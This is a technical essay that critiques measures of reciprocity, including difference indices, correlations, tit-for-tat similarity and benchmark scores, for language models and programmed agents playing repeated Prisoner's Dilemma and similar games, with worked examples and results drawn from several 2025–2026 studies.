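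The table also shows why the raw retaliation rate, 1 − *q*, which Affonso includes among the paper's measures, needs a baseline. GPT-5 Nano has a higher rate than Opus 4.6, 99.0 percent against 95.5 percent, only because it hardly ever cooperates. Relative to each model's defection rate in round 1, retaliation is 1.4 points for GPT-5 Nano and 95.5 points for Opus 4.6.

These results still don't show that the models fail to reward kindness. The four Claude models at the top of the table cooperated in every opening round, and reward cannot exceed 1 − *n*, which for them is zero. They could not cooperate more after kindness, however strongly they might reward it in a setting that left them room to do so. This ceiling is common. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) asked each of five models 50 times for its opening move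 in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Four of the five cooperated every time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 41 times. In Affonso's data, Gemini 3.1 Pro is a better test than the Claude models, because it could have increased its cooperation by 37.5 points after kindness but barely increased it.

The opening move is also partly strategic. When Pal, Mallela and colleagues told the models how likely the game was to end after each round, Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated less often on its first move as that probability rose. The expected length of the game should not have mattered if the first move showed only how the model treats a stranger.

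Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that six recent models always defected when they played the Prisoner's Dilemma and three similar games only once. If Opus 4.6 did the same, its neutral rate would be 0, its reward 92.8 points and its retaliation −4.5. The round-1 baseline makes the model purely retaliatory, but this one would make it almost purely rewarding with the same *p* and *q*. Some of those 92.8 points would reflect self-interest, though, as with any one-shot baseline for a repeated game.

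Even the units of the payoffs can change how often a model cooperates. Han and colleagues multiplied every payoff in a Prisoner's Dilemma by each of ten constants between 0.01 and 1,000, which leaves the players' incentives unchanged. Across the ten versions, the share of cooperative opening moves varied by 18 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 76 for Grok 4.20. A neutral rate measured in round 1 is therefore specific to both the model and the prompt.

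The announced last round also biases the calculation, by lowering *p*. Gemini 3.1 Pro never cooperated in round 10, when its partner could no longer respond. Affonso's counts allow a rough correction. The model played 56 games, so 56 of its round pairs end in a round 10 defection. It cooperated in about 164 of the 261 pairs in which the partner had cooperated first. If the partner cooperated in round 9 at its average rate, 29 of the 56 final pairs are among those 261. Excluding them raises *p* to 164/232, or 71 percent, and reward from 0.3 points to 8. If all 56 are among the 261, excluding them raises *p* to 80 percent and reward to 17.5 points. So Gemini 3.1 Pro may well reward cooperation a little, though its retaliation would still be at least three times as large.

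Models differ in how they respond to knowing when a game will end. Pal, Mallela and colleagues had five models play each other and told them that the game would last exactly ten rounds. Only GPT-5 defected in the last round. When the prompt said "at least ten rounds" instead, all five cooperated throughout.

### Pooling different games and partners

Pooling games can produce a nonzero reciprocity index even for an agent that doesn't respond to its partner at all. For example, an agent might toss a coin before each game and then make the same move in all ten rounds, whatever its partner does, while the partner plays tit-for-tat. In a game where the agent cooperates, the partner does too, which gives nine pairs in which the agent cooperates after cooperation. In a game where the agent defects, the partner cooperates once and then copies the defections, which gives one pair in which the agent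 defects after cooperation and eight in which it defects after defection.

With equal numbers of the two kinds of game, *p* is 9/10 and *q* is 0. The index is 90 points, higher than that of any of the 25 models, and Affonso's rules would classify the agent as a grudge-holder. But only the partner responded to the other player's moves, and pooling the games misattributes those responses to the agent. An agent that always cooperated in one of the ten games and always defected in another would produce the same numbers. Several of Affonso's programs copy their partner's last move or nearly do, so the problem could arise in this data.

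But it can't explain everything. Affonso reports that in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma the frontier Claude models cooperated fully with always-cooperate and far less with always-defect. Neither program copies anything, so those models were responding to their partners. It is still unclear how much of an 88-point index comes from that response.

The games also differ in what counts as cooperation. In a public goods game, each player has three partners, and everyone can contribute anything from 0 to 10 tokens, so an experimenter has to choose a cut-off for cooperation. It isn't clear that the figures include all ten games. According to the paper's methods section, the bar game lasts 20 rounds, but every model has exactly nine round pairs per game, which fits only ten-round games.

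LLaMA 3.3 70B's index can depend heavily on the set-up. In Affonso's data it is the only anti-reciprocator, cooperating after 14.3 percent of cooperative moves and 22.2 percent of defections. Pal, Mallela and colleagues tested the same model on the Prisoner's Dilemma alone, with prompts that described the previous round and asked for the next move. Out of 50 trials in each situation, it cooperated 50 times after mutual cooperation, 49 times after exploiting its partner, 28 times after mutual defection and 13 times after its partner had exploited it. Whatever the mix of these situations, *p* is at least 98 percent and *q* at most 56 percent, so the index is at least 42 points, compared with −7.9 in Affonso's table. Pooling is only one possible explanation for the difference, because the prompts and sampling settings differed as well as the games. But "anti-reciprocator" is not a fixed property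 of this model.

### Newer measurements

The coin-tossing agent scores highly because it repeats its own moves and its partner copies them. Han and colleagues separate these two influences. They compute the effect of the partner's last move twice, once for rounds after the agent itself cooperated and once for rounds after it defected, and average the two differences. They call this average reciprocity. A matching calculation gives persistence, the effect of the agent's own last move. Each of five models played 2,000 ten-round games against itself:

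| Model | Reciprocity (points) | Persistence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.3 | 28.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 16.9 | 57.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 14.1 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | −9.5 | 74.9 |

All five models depended more on their own last move than on their partner's, though only slightly more in Haiku's case. Affonso's table gives Haiku an index of 63.4 points, more than twice the figure here. Removing persistence may explain some of that gap, but Han and colleagues also told each model that it was cooperative or selfish, wrote the prompts in five languages and varied the payoffs, so the two numbers are not directly comparable.

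This is a better measure of whether a model responds to its partner, but swapping the labels changes neither it nor *p* − *q*. Haiku's 24.3 points could be all reward, all retaliation or any mixture of the two.

Ufeoshi and colleagues tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which are newer than the Claude and GPT versions in the other two studies. Their paper does not report *p* or *q*. They told two copies of a model how the previous round had ended, let each decide whether to apologise, showed each the other's decision, and then asked both for their next move. Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated about 46 percent of the time with a copy that had exploited it and then apologised, whereas in Affonso's games it cooperated after only one of 243 defections. It almost always cooperated after mutual defection. When a copy had exploited Claude Opus 4.8, Claude cooperated about 76 percent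 of the time if the copy apologised and about 46 percent if it did not. Affonso's *q* for Opus 4.6, an older model in a different test, is 4.5 percent.

An apology explains part of the difference, but Opus 4.8 often cooperated without one. The histories also differ, since Ufeoshi and colleagues described one or two earlier rounds, while many of the defections in Affonso's games came from programs that defect repeatedly. A low *q* against such programs may mean only that the model has detected this pattern, and the same model may still cooperate after a single defection.

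## Correlation with the partner's last move and a benchmark total that adds retaliation to forgiveness

In *M3-BENCH*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) include a correlation index among the measures for a benchmark of 24 games, from a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma to the party game Werewolf. They tested 11 language models and 50 people. Each model played 50 games without messages and 50 with them against each type of opponent, including tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, always-defect and a player that moves at random. The models date from late 2025, so their scores are now most useful as examples of how the scoring works.

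### Two definitions of reciprocity

The appendices define reciprocity in two ways. In a list of core behavioural indicators, it is *p* − *q*, the difference index. In a second list, used for a personality-style portrait of each model, it is the correlation between the agent's current action and the opponent's previous one.

Forgiveness also has two definitions. In the first list, it is how often the agent cooperates when its partner has just cooperated after defecting the round before. In the second, it is the probability that the agent returns to cooperation after its partner has defected. In both lists, retaliation is the raw retaliation rate, 1 − *q*.

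Xie and colleagues distinguish positive from negative reciprocity, but their portrait treats the two as one trait. The measures they suggest for it include *p* and *q* separately, which is more informative than either single index, but they don't include a neutral rate.

Tit-for-tat scores 1 on both definitions of reciprocity, as long as its partner cooperates at some times and defects at others. For most other agents, the two definitions give different scores, and the correlation also depends on which partner the agent plays.

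### How the correlation depends on the partner

Count cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Let *x* be the share of rounds in which the partner cooperates, and *y* the share in which the agent cooperates in the round after. For a reactive agent, *y* = *q* + *rx*. The partner cooperates and the agent then does the same in a share *px* of rounds, so the covariance of the two moves is

*px* − *xy* = *x*(*p* − *y*) = *rx*(1 − *x*).

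The last step uses *p* − *y* = *r*(1 − *x*). Dividing by the two standard deviations, √(*x*(1 − *x*)) and √(*y*(1 − *y*)), gives

correlation = *r* × √(*x*(1 − *x*)) / √(*y*(1 − *y*)).

This is the ordinary Pearson correlation. When each variable takes only two values, it equals the phi coefficient, by a theorem in *smartcor* (2026).

The rewarding and retaliating agents, which both have an *r* of 2/3, get these correlations with three different partners:

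| Partner mix (*x*) | Rewarding agent cooperates (*y*) | Its correlation | Retaliating agent cooperates (*y*) | Its correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.41 |

The rewarding agent looks about twice as reciprocal as the retaliating one when the partner usually cooperates, and the order reverses when the partner usually defects. Neither agent has changed its behaviour, and *r* is the same in every row.

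The correlation is high when the two players' moves are nearly the same, as when a rewarding agent faces a mostly cooperative partner and so cooperates almost all the time. *Measuring Dependence between Events* (Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth, 2024) shows that phi measures how close two events are to being identical, and that it can be far below 1 even when one event depends on the other as strongly as their frequencies allow. In its example, a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in the 1890s, about 1 percent of vaccinated patients died, compared with 12 percent of unvaccinated patients, but phi is only 0.23 because most patients in both groups recovered.

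Giving every model the same opponents doesn't equalize how often its partners cooperate, because many opponents respond to the model's moves. By Affonso's counts, Gemini 3.1 Pro's partners cooperated in 52 percent of the rounds used in the calculation and Gemini 3 Pro's in 67 percent, although both models played only against fixed programs.

The same problem arises when chemists test programs that predict whether a compound is toxic. They often use the same correlation, called Matthews' correlation coefficient. Here *p* corresponds to the share of toxic compounds that the program correctly labels toxic, 1 − *q* to the share of harmless compounds that it correctly labels harmless, and *x* to the share of tested compounds that are toxic. *Mind your prevalence!* (Guesné, Hanser and colleagues, 2024) constructs a case in which a program does worse on both kinds of compound in a second test, yet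 its correlation rises because the share of toxic compounds has changed.

This can happen with agents too. The retaliating agent scores 0.41 with a partner that cooperates 90 percent of the time. An agent with a *p* of 0.6 and a *q* of 0.05 responds less strongly, with an *r* of 0.55, but it scores 0.56 with a partner that cooperates 60 percent of the time.

Guesné and colleagues recommend recalculating the correlation as if the two kinds of case were equally common. For agents this means setting *x* to 1/2, which makes different tests comparable but also gives every agent the same score as its mirror image. The rewarding and retaliating agents, for example, both score 0.71. An agent that rewards and retaliates equally, with a neutral rate of 1/2, a *p* of 5/6 and a *q* of 1/6, scores slightly less, 0.67, although its *r* is also 2/3.

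Pohle and colleagues prefer other measures, one of which is Yule's *Q*. For a reactive agent it is

*Q* = (*p* − *q*)/(*p* + *q* − 2*pq*),

which does not contain *x* at all. But *Q* reaches its maximum of 1 if the agent never defects after cooperation, or if it never cooperates after defection. The rewarding agent meets the first condition and the retaliating agent the second, so both score 1, the same as tit-for-tat. A better measure of dependence removes the influence of the partner and leaves the two directions of reciprocity as mixed as before.

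### Games without a correlation

The correlation is undefined if either player always makes the same move, because the formula then divides zero by zero. It is therefore never defined for always-cooperate or always-defect, whereas their *p* − *q* is 0 as long as the partner's moves vary. It is also undefined for two tit-for-tat players who cooperate throughout, and it becomes undefined once two rewarding agents settle into constant cooperation or two retaliating agents settle into constant defection.

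For the portraits, Xie and colleagues calculate each indicator for each game, then average the available values. A correlation-based reciprocity score therefore uses only games in which both players varied their moves.

Leaving out games where the correlation is undefined can distort the average badly. The benchmark's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma lasts ten rounds, which gives nine pairs of moves. Suppose the partner defects exactly once, before the last round. The rewarding agent cooperates after each of the eight cooperative moves. One time in three it also cooperates after the defection, so its nine responses are identical and the correlation is undefined. Two times in three it defects after the defection, and the correlation is exactly 1. Its average over the games that count is therefore 1, so it looks like perfect tit-for-tat. The retaliating agent averages about 0.46 against the same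 partner. If the partner instead cooperates exactly once, the two agents' averages are swapped.

### Slopes in games with graded moves

The benchmark's score for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma contains neither *p* − *q* nor the correlation as an item of its own. Slopes and correlations enter the scores of three other games:

- In the public goods game, the measure is how much a player's contribution rises with those of the others.
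- In the gift-exchange game, an employer chooses a wage from 0 to 10 and a worker then chooses an effort from 0 to 10. The measure is the slope of effort on wage.
- In the network trust game, six players send tokens to their neighbours, the tokens triple on the way, and the neighbours decide how much to return. The measure is reciprocity between neighbours.

The scoring rules convert any measure that runs from −1 to 1, such as a correlation, to a scale from 0 to 1. An agent whose moves are unrelated to its partner's has a correlation of 0, so it scores 0.5.

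A slope has the same weakness as *p* − *q*. Suppose two workers both regard a wage of 5 as neutral. The first only rewards good wages, giving an effort of 3 at any wage up to 5 and one more unit for each unit of wage above that. The second only retaliates against bad wages, giving an effort of 8 at any wage of 5 or more and one unit less for each unit of wage below that. If the employer tries every wage from 0 to 10 equally often, the best-fitting line of effort against wage has a slope of 0.5 for both workers.

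The slope also depends on the range of wages the partner pays. If the employer pays only between 5 and 10, the slope is 1 for the first worker and 0 for the second, and the reverse is true if the employer pays only between 0 and 5. Graded moves help here because a researcher can plot effort against wage and see where the line bends.

### Six items for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

The behaviour score for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is the unweighted average of six items, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rises with four of them: the rates of cooperation, retaliation and forgiveness, and payoff efficiency (the two players' joint payoff as a share of the maximum). It falls with the other two, defection in the final rounds and how often the agent switches moves.

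The table below applies these rules to five reactive strategies, each playing against a partner who chooses every move by coin toss. The payoffs are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, the first move is excluded, and forgiveness follows the first of the two definitions.

| Item | Rewarding agent | Retaliating agent | Tit-for-tat | Always-cooperate | Always-defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
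| Retaliation rate | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Forgiveness rate | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation in final rounds | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| Steadiness (no switching) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Payoff efficiency | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| **Average × 100** | **73** | **60** | **71** | **82** | **43** |

A reactive strategy ignores what its partner did two rounds ago, so its forgiveness rate is simply *p*. The retaliation and forgiveness items then add up to

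(1 − *q*) + *p* = 1 + *r*.

The total therefore includes the difference index, in the form of its retaliation and forgiveness items. The forgiveness item measures cooperation after the partner has returned to cooperating, so it doesn't counterbalance retaliation, even though the names sound like opposites. A retaliating agent can make up for a lower forgiveness score with a higher retaliation score. The rewarding agent scores 0.67 on retaliation and 1 on forgiveness, the retaliating agent scores 1 and 0.67, and both get 1.67 when the two items are added.

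With the second definition of forgiveness, the pair would contribute nothing. If forgiveness means cooperating in the round after a defection, it equals *q*, and the two items add up to 1 for every agent. The benchmark's scoring seems to use the first definition, because Xie and colleagues illustrate a score with an agent whose retaliation is about 70 percent and whose forgiveness is about 80 percent. Those figures could not exceed 100 percent together under the second. (The six values in their illustration average 84, although they offer it as an example of a score of 89.)

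Language models are not purely reactive, so for them the sum is only approximately 1 + *r*. If a model tends to repeat its own moves, as those that Han and colleagues tested do, then after retaliating it will be slow to return to cooperation when its partner does. Its forgiveness rate is then lower than its overall *p*, so the two items add up to less than 1 + *r*. The forgiveness item then measures how quickly an agent resumes cooperating after its partner does, which the difference index misses.

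### Full marks for always-defect

Always-defect gets 1 out of 1 for retaliation, although its partner's defections have no effect on it.

Always-defect gets full marks for retaliation but normally scores 0 for forgiveness, so its total is 1 out of 2, the same as every other unresponsive agent. But a forgiveness rate exists only if the partner defects and then cooperates. A partner that also always defects never does this, so nothing offsets the full marks for retaliation.

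The published behaviour scores for the repeated game are 47 for always-defect, 50 for the random player, 84 for tit-for-tat and 86 for generous tit-for-tat. If all six items counted, always-defect would need a payoff efficiency of 0.82 to reach 47. With the common payoffs, its maximum is 0.83, against a partner that cooperates in every round, so an average of 0.82 over a pool that includes tit-for-tat and random play is very unlikely. Dropping the missing forgiveness item gives a better fit. In a game between two always-defect players, the remaining five items are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1/3, which average 0.47. That match could be a coincidence, since always-defect also played other opponents.

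### What the other four items recover

In the coin-tossing example, the other four items separate the rewarding agent from the retaliating one by 13 points. Steadiness contributes nothing to the gap, because swapping the labels "cooperate" and "defect" doesn't change how often an agent switches. The cooperation rate and cooperation in the final rounds account for most of it, and payoff efficiency accounts for the rest. All three rise when the agent cooperates more, for whatever reason, so always-cooperate, which neither rewards nor retaliates, has the highest score in the table, 11 points above tit-for-tat.

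These items are useful for a buyer who wants a cooperative agent, and they prevent always-defect from doing well. But they include no neutral rate. The purely rewarding and purely retaliating agents described earlier both have a *p* of 0.9 and a *q* of 0.2. If the neutral rate sets the first move, their totals over ten rounds with the coin-tossing partner differ by less than 2 points out of 100.

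A very high total does limit what an agent can be like. The other four items can add at most 4 to the sum, so if *S* is the average on a scale from 0 to 1, a reactive agent must have

*r* ≥ 6*S* − 5,

provided that every item has a value. GPT-5.1 has the highest behaviour score, 96, which implies an *r* of at least 0.76. By the same argument its *p* is at least 0.76 and its *q* at most 0.24, so it must respond strongly to its partner. The limit weakens quickly as scores fall. Claude Opus 4.5, with 93, has an *r* of at least 0.58. Kimi-K2-Thinking scores 84, the same as tit-for-tat, but its *r* could be as low as 0.04 where tit-for-tat's is 1.

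The benchmark also includes a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as the repeated version. The cooperation rate in that game could serve as the neutral rate *n*, with the usual drawback of a one-shot baseline. However, the published score for the game is also an average of several items, so readers can't work out the cooperation rate from it.

### Three views instead of one score

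Xie and colleagues do not want readers to judge a model by its behaviour score alone. They also rate the reasons a model gives for its moves and the messages it sends, and they keep the three ratings separate so that contradictions between them stay visible. They write that the benchmark is not meant to show that higher scores are always better. Consistent with this, retaliation raises a model's score in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma but counts against its agreeableness in the portrait.

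Rating the stated reasons provides some information that the behaviour score lacks. A language model reads each explanation and separately rates the intention to reciprocate, to punish and to forgive. In one ten-round game that Xie and colleagues describe, Kimi-K2-Thinking cooperated with GPT-5.1 for nine rounds and defected in the tenth. Its behaviour score was still 93 for rounds four to nine, but the rating for self-interest in its explanations had already risen from 34 to 63, which would have given a reader some warning of the defection. That rating reached 94 in the last round.

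A model's explanations are weaker evidence than its moves. Xie and colleagues accept that a model's stated reasons may not reflect how it made its decision. A model could also explain a defection as punishment when it would have defected anyway, and only a comparison with its neutral behaviour could reveal that.

Keeping the three views apart does not separate the two directions of reciprocity either, because the behaviour view itself adds retaliation to forgiveness. The default task score averages the three views with equal weights, and the level and overall scores average the tasks. Tewolde and colleagues instead plot how often each model chose each action after each action of its partner, so readers can see *p* and *q* separately.

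## Similarity to tit-for-tat in ten-round games

A similarity index counts how often an agent moves as tit-for-tat would. The two agree when the agent cooperates after cooperation, with probability *p*, or defects after defection, with probability 1 − *q*. If the partner cooperates in a share *x* of rounds, then, leaving out the first move,

similarity = *xp* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *q*).

| Agent | *x* = 0.1 | *x* = 0.5 | *x* = 0.9 |
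|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding agent | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Retaliating agent | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Always-cooperate | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Always-defect | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

When the partner cooperates half the time, the formula reduces to (1 + *r*)/2, so the rewarding and retaliating agents tie at 0.83. With other partners, which of the two scores higher depends on the partner mix, as it does for the correlation.

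Another problem with similarity is that agents that ignore their partner can score very highly. Always-cooperate scores *x*, so with a partner that cooperates 90 percent of the time it scores 0.9, well above the retaliating agent, which does respond to its partner. Always-defect scores 0.9 with a partner that defects 90 percent of the time.

An experimenter can correct for this by subtracting the agreement expected from an agent that cooperates equally often but ignores its partner. For a reactive agent the remainder is 2*rx*(1 − *x*), which is 0 for always-cooperate and always-defect. But the remainder depends on the agent only through *r*, so the rewarding and retaliating agents now get the same score as each other with any given partner.

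### A tit-for-tat percentage for learning agents

Researchers reported tit-for-tat percentages before they tested language models. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a training method for agents that learn while their partner is also learning. Unlike an ordinary learner, which treats its partner's strategy as fixed, a LOLA learner accounts for how a change in its own strategy will affect the partner's next learning step.

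Pairs of learners played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gave each player −1 a round and mutual defection gave each −2. At the end of 50 training runs, the LOLA pairs averaged −1.06 a round and had a tit-for-tat percentage of 81.0. Ordinary learners averaged −1.98 and had a percentage of 20.8. When the learners had to estimate from play how each change to their strategy would affect their payoffs, the percentages were 66.4 for LOLA pairs and 20.0 for ordinary learners.

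Foerster and colleagues describe the 20.8 as the probability of agents playing tit-for-tat, but it is hard to interpret because they also report that these ordinary learners learned to defect in every situation. Their strategies specify a move for five situations: the opening and the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Always-defect agrees with tit-for-tat in two of the five, which gives 40 percent, not 20.8. Counting agreement over actual play doesn't give 20.8 either, because two always-defect players agree with tit-for-tat in every round after the first.

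Even a plain agreement rate of 81 percent would not show whether the learners were rewarding cooperation or retaliating against defection. With a partner that cooperates half the time, a *p* of 1 and a *q* of 0.38 would produce that rate, and so would a *p* of 0.62 and a *q* of 0. The paper's plot of cooperation after each outcome shows that in most runs the LOLA learners cooperated at the start and after their partner cooperated, and defected after their partner defected. If the opening move counts as neutral behaviour, the learners retaliated against defection but did not reward cooperation.

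Later papers mostly kept the label. *COLA* (2022) calls LOLA one of the first general learning methods to discover tit-for-tat. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) describes LOLA agents as cooperating after cooperation and defecting after defection "with high probability".

### Matching language models to four rules

In a study accepted by the journal *Interface Focus*, Han and colleagues also compared their five models with the rules tit-for-tat, always-cooperate, always-defect and win-stay-lose-shift. The models played 10,000 games, each between two copies of the same model. The games covered every combination of ten payoff scales, five languages and four pairings of a "cooperative" or "selfish" instruction, with ten repeats of each. The prompt described a criminal interrogation, gave the payoffs as penalties to minimise, and stated the number of rounds.

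Each game yields two records, one per player, of ten moves each. For each record, Han and colleagues checked which of the four rules would have produced exactly those moves against that partner, and counted how many moves departed from the closest-matching rule.

Several rules often fit the same record. Always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift fit equally well if both players cooperate throughout, because they differ only in what they do after a defection. Always-defect never ties with the others, since it is the only one of the four that opens with defection.

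Pal, Mallela and colleagues asked models for a move after each possible outcome of the previous round. Claude Sonnet 4 defected only if it had cooperated and its partner had defected, whereas GPT-4o defected after every outcome except mutual cooperation. Two GPT-4o players would therefore never return to cooperation after a single defection. But in games of at least ten rounds, both models cooperated every time, so an observer would have seen no difference between them, and both would have had a similarity to tit-for-tat of 1.

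When several rules fitted, or none did, Han and colleagues used a small neural network to choose a label. They had trained it on simulated games between the four rules and random opponents. The network could choose only among the fitting rules if there were any, and among all four if there were none. Across the five models and a sixth that appears only in the appendix, the labels break down as follows:

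| Label | Records | Only this rule fits | Several rules fit | No rule fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 11,312 | 23.6% | 36.9% | 39.6% |
| Always-defect | 7,439 | 35.6% | 0% | 64.4% |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 2,972 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 97.1% |
| Tit-for-tat | 2,277 | 5.4% | 0% | 94.6% |

Nearly 95 percent of the records labelled tit-for-tat contain at least one move that tit-for-tat would not have made. Only about 120 records fit tit-for-tat and no other rule. About 4,200 records labelled always-cooperate also fit tit-for-tat perfectly. A record can fit both always-cooperate and another rule only if the partner cooperated in each of the first nine rounds, and in that case tit-for-tat always fits too.

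Han and colleagues report which rule a record most resembles and do not claim to have identified the rule a model follows, because ten rounds are too few to separate the rules reliably and a model may be following a rule that isn't among the four. The network's accuracy on simulated games was 98 percent when the players made few errors, but 81 percent when they made errors in a fifth of their moves. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano departed from the rule they most resembled about that often, in 2.1 rounds out of ten.

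The labels also vary with the units of the payoffs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's share of tit-for-tat labels was 17 percent with the standard penalties and 2 percent when the penalties were a tenth as large, although the incentives were the same.

Counting departures from tit-for-tat doesn't separate rewarding from retaliating either. If two rewarding agents play each other for ten rounds and open at their neutral rate, each departs from tit-for-tat 1.3 times on average. Two retaliating agents each depart an average of 1.0 times. The whole difference comes from the opening move.

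### A base level and three contrasts

Han and colleagues also analyse the models without assigning them to rules. They start from four rates of cooperation, one for each outcome of the previous round. In p_CD, for example, the first letter is the agent's own last move and the second is its partner's, so p_CD is the rate of cooperation after the agent cooperated and its partner defected. They then rewrite the four rates as a base level and three contrasts:

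base level = (p_CC + p_CD + p_DC + p_DD)/4

reciprocity = [(p_CC − p_CD) + (p_DC − p_DD)]/2

persistence = [(p_CC − p_DC) + (p_CD − p_DD)]/2

matching = [(p_CC − p_CD) − (p_DC − p_DD)]/2

Reciprocity is the average effect of the partner's last move on whether the agent cooperates, and persistence is the average effect of the agent's own last move. Matching is positive if the agent tends to cooperate after rounds in which both players made the same move, as win-stay-lose-shift does.

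| Rule | p_CC | p_CD | p_DC | p_DD | Base level | Reciprocity | Persistence | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always-defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeat own last move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rewarding agent | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
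| Retaliating agent | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

Han and colleagues plot reciprocity against persistence. Always-cooperate, always-defect and win-stay-lose-shift all lie at the origin of that plot. The first two are there because they never respond to anything. Win-stay-lose-shift responds to every outcome, but its responses average to zero. After it cooperates, it is 100 percentage points more likely to cooperate again if its partner also cooperated. After it defects, it is 100 percentage points less likely to cooperate if its partner cooperated. The effect of its own last move cancels in the same way.

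Matching separates win-stay-lose-shift from always-cooperate and always-defect, but only the base level separates those two from each other. A report that omits the base level would therefore describe a model that always cooperates and one that never does in the same way. The base level is also the only one of the four numbers that differs between the rewarding and retaliating agents.

The four numbers contain the same information as the four rates, so they can't supply a neutral rate. The base level is an average over rounds in which the partner had already acted. The purely rewarding and purely retaliating agents that share a *p* of 0.9 and a *q* of 0.2 therefore also share a base level of 0.55 and a reciprocity of 0.7.

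### Five models that depend more on their own last move

The study's appendix gives estimates of the three contrasts, shown here in percentage points with 95 percent intervals. The last two columns are calculated from the others. Adding matching to reciprocity gives the effect of the partner's move after the model cooperated, and subtracting matching from reciprocity gives the effect after the model defected.

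| Model | Reciprocity | Persistence | Matching | Partner's effect after own cooperation | Partner's effect after own defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.3 (22.7 to 25.8) | 28.8 (27.3 to 30.3) | 17.2 (15.9 to 18.6) | 41.5 | 7.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 18.9 (17.5 to 20.3) | 69.0 (67.6 to 70.4) | 0.7 (−0.6 to 1.9) | 19.6 | 18.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 16.9 (15.3 to 18.5) | 57.3 (55.5 to 59.0) | 2.0 (0.6 to 3.5) | 18.9 | 14.9 |
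| GPT-5.4 Nano | 14.1 (12.7 to 15.6) | 27.7 (26.3 to 29.1) | 5.3 (4.0 to 6.6) | 19.4 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | −9.5 (−10.7 to −8.3) | 74.9 (73.5 to 76.2) | −8.5 (−9.6 to −7.4) | −18.0 | −1.0 |

Persistence exceeds reciprocity in all five models, but only narrowly for Claude Haiku. When Han and colleagues accounted for the similarity between games that differ only in payoff scale, the interval for Haiku's difference ran from 0.1 to 9.2 points.

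Claude Haiku responds to its partner's last move mainly when it has just cooperated itself. After it has defected, that move makes a difference of only 7 points, so a partner who returns to cooperation gets little response at first. Grok responds about equally in both situations. Models with an average reciprocity of around 20 points can therefore behave quite differently.

Qwen's reciprocity is negative, meaning it cooperated less after its partner cooperated than after its partner defected. Nearly all of this difference comes from rounds after Qwen had cooperated. The sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, also has negative reciprocity, at −17.1 points.

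Some of the persistence probably comes from the instructions rather than a tendency to repeat moves, because the estimates combine games played under different instructions. Qwen cooperated in 7 percent of rounds when told that it was cooperative and in 80 percent when told that it was selfish. Han and colleagues suggest that this may be because the interrogation story leaves it unclear whether to cooperate with the other suspect or with the interrogators.

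Suppose Qwen had chosen each move at those two rates, independently of earlier moves. If its last move was cooperative, it would probably have received the "selfish" instruction, and so would probably cooperate again. Its measured persistence would be 54 points, while Han and colleagues found 75. This would not create any reciprocity, because an agent's own instruction does not predict its partner's. Estimating persistence separately for each instruction would show how much is left.

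Rounds should also be separated by language and payoff scale, because both players in a game share them. Grok cooperated in 27 percent of rounds at the smallest payoffs and in 91 percent at twice the standard payoffs. Pooling these rounds would create false reciprocity, just as pooling different games can, because a partner's cooperation would be a sign of the larger payoffs. Han and colleagues avoid this by plotting each scale and language separately.

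Persistence was not the larger contrast in some older games without such instructions. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in tournaments that also included ten programmed strategies, and published all four conditional rates. In the tournament where each game had a 10 percent chance of ending after every round, the formulas give:

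| Model | Base level | Reciprocity | Persistence | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 39 | 54 | 36 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 54 | 37 | 42 |

The models, opponents and prompts all differ from those in the newer study, so the comparison can't show why reciprocity was stronger here. But it suggests that persistence does not always dominate in language models.

The two older models also have almost the same reciprocity and persistence scores. Yet GPT-4o mini cooperated after 15.5 percent of the rounds in which its partner had exploited it, and Gemini after only 3.4 percent. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe Gemini as ruthless and OpenAI's models as highly cooperative, a contrast that reciprocity and persistence alone would not show.

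### Mistaking persistence for negative reciprocity

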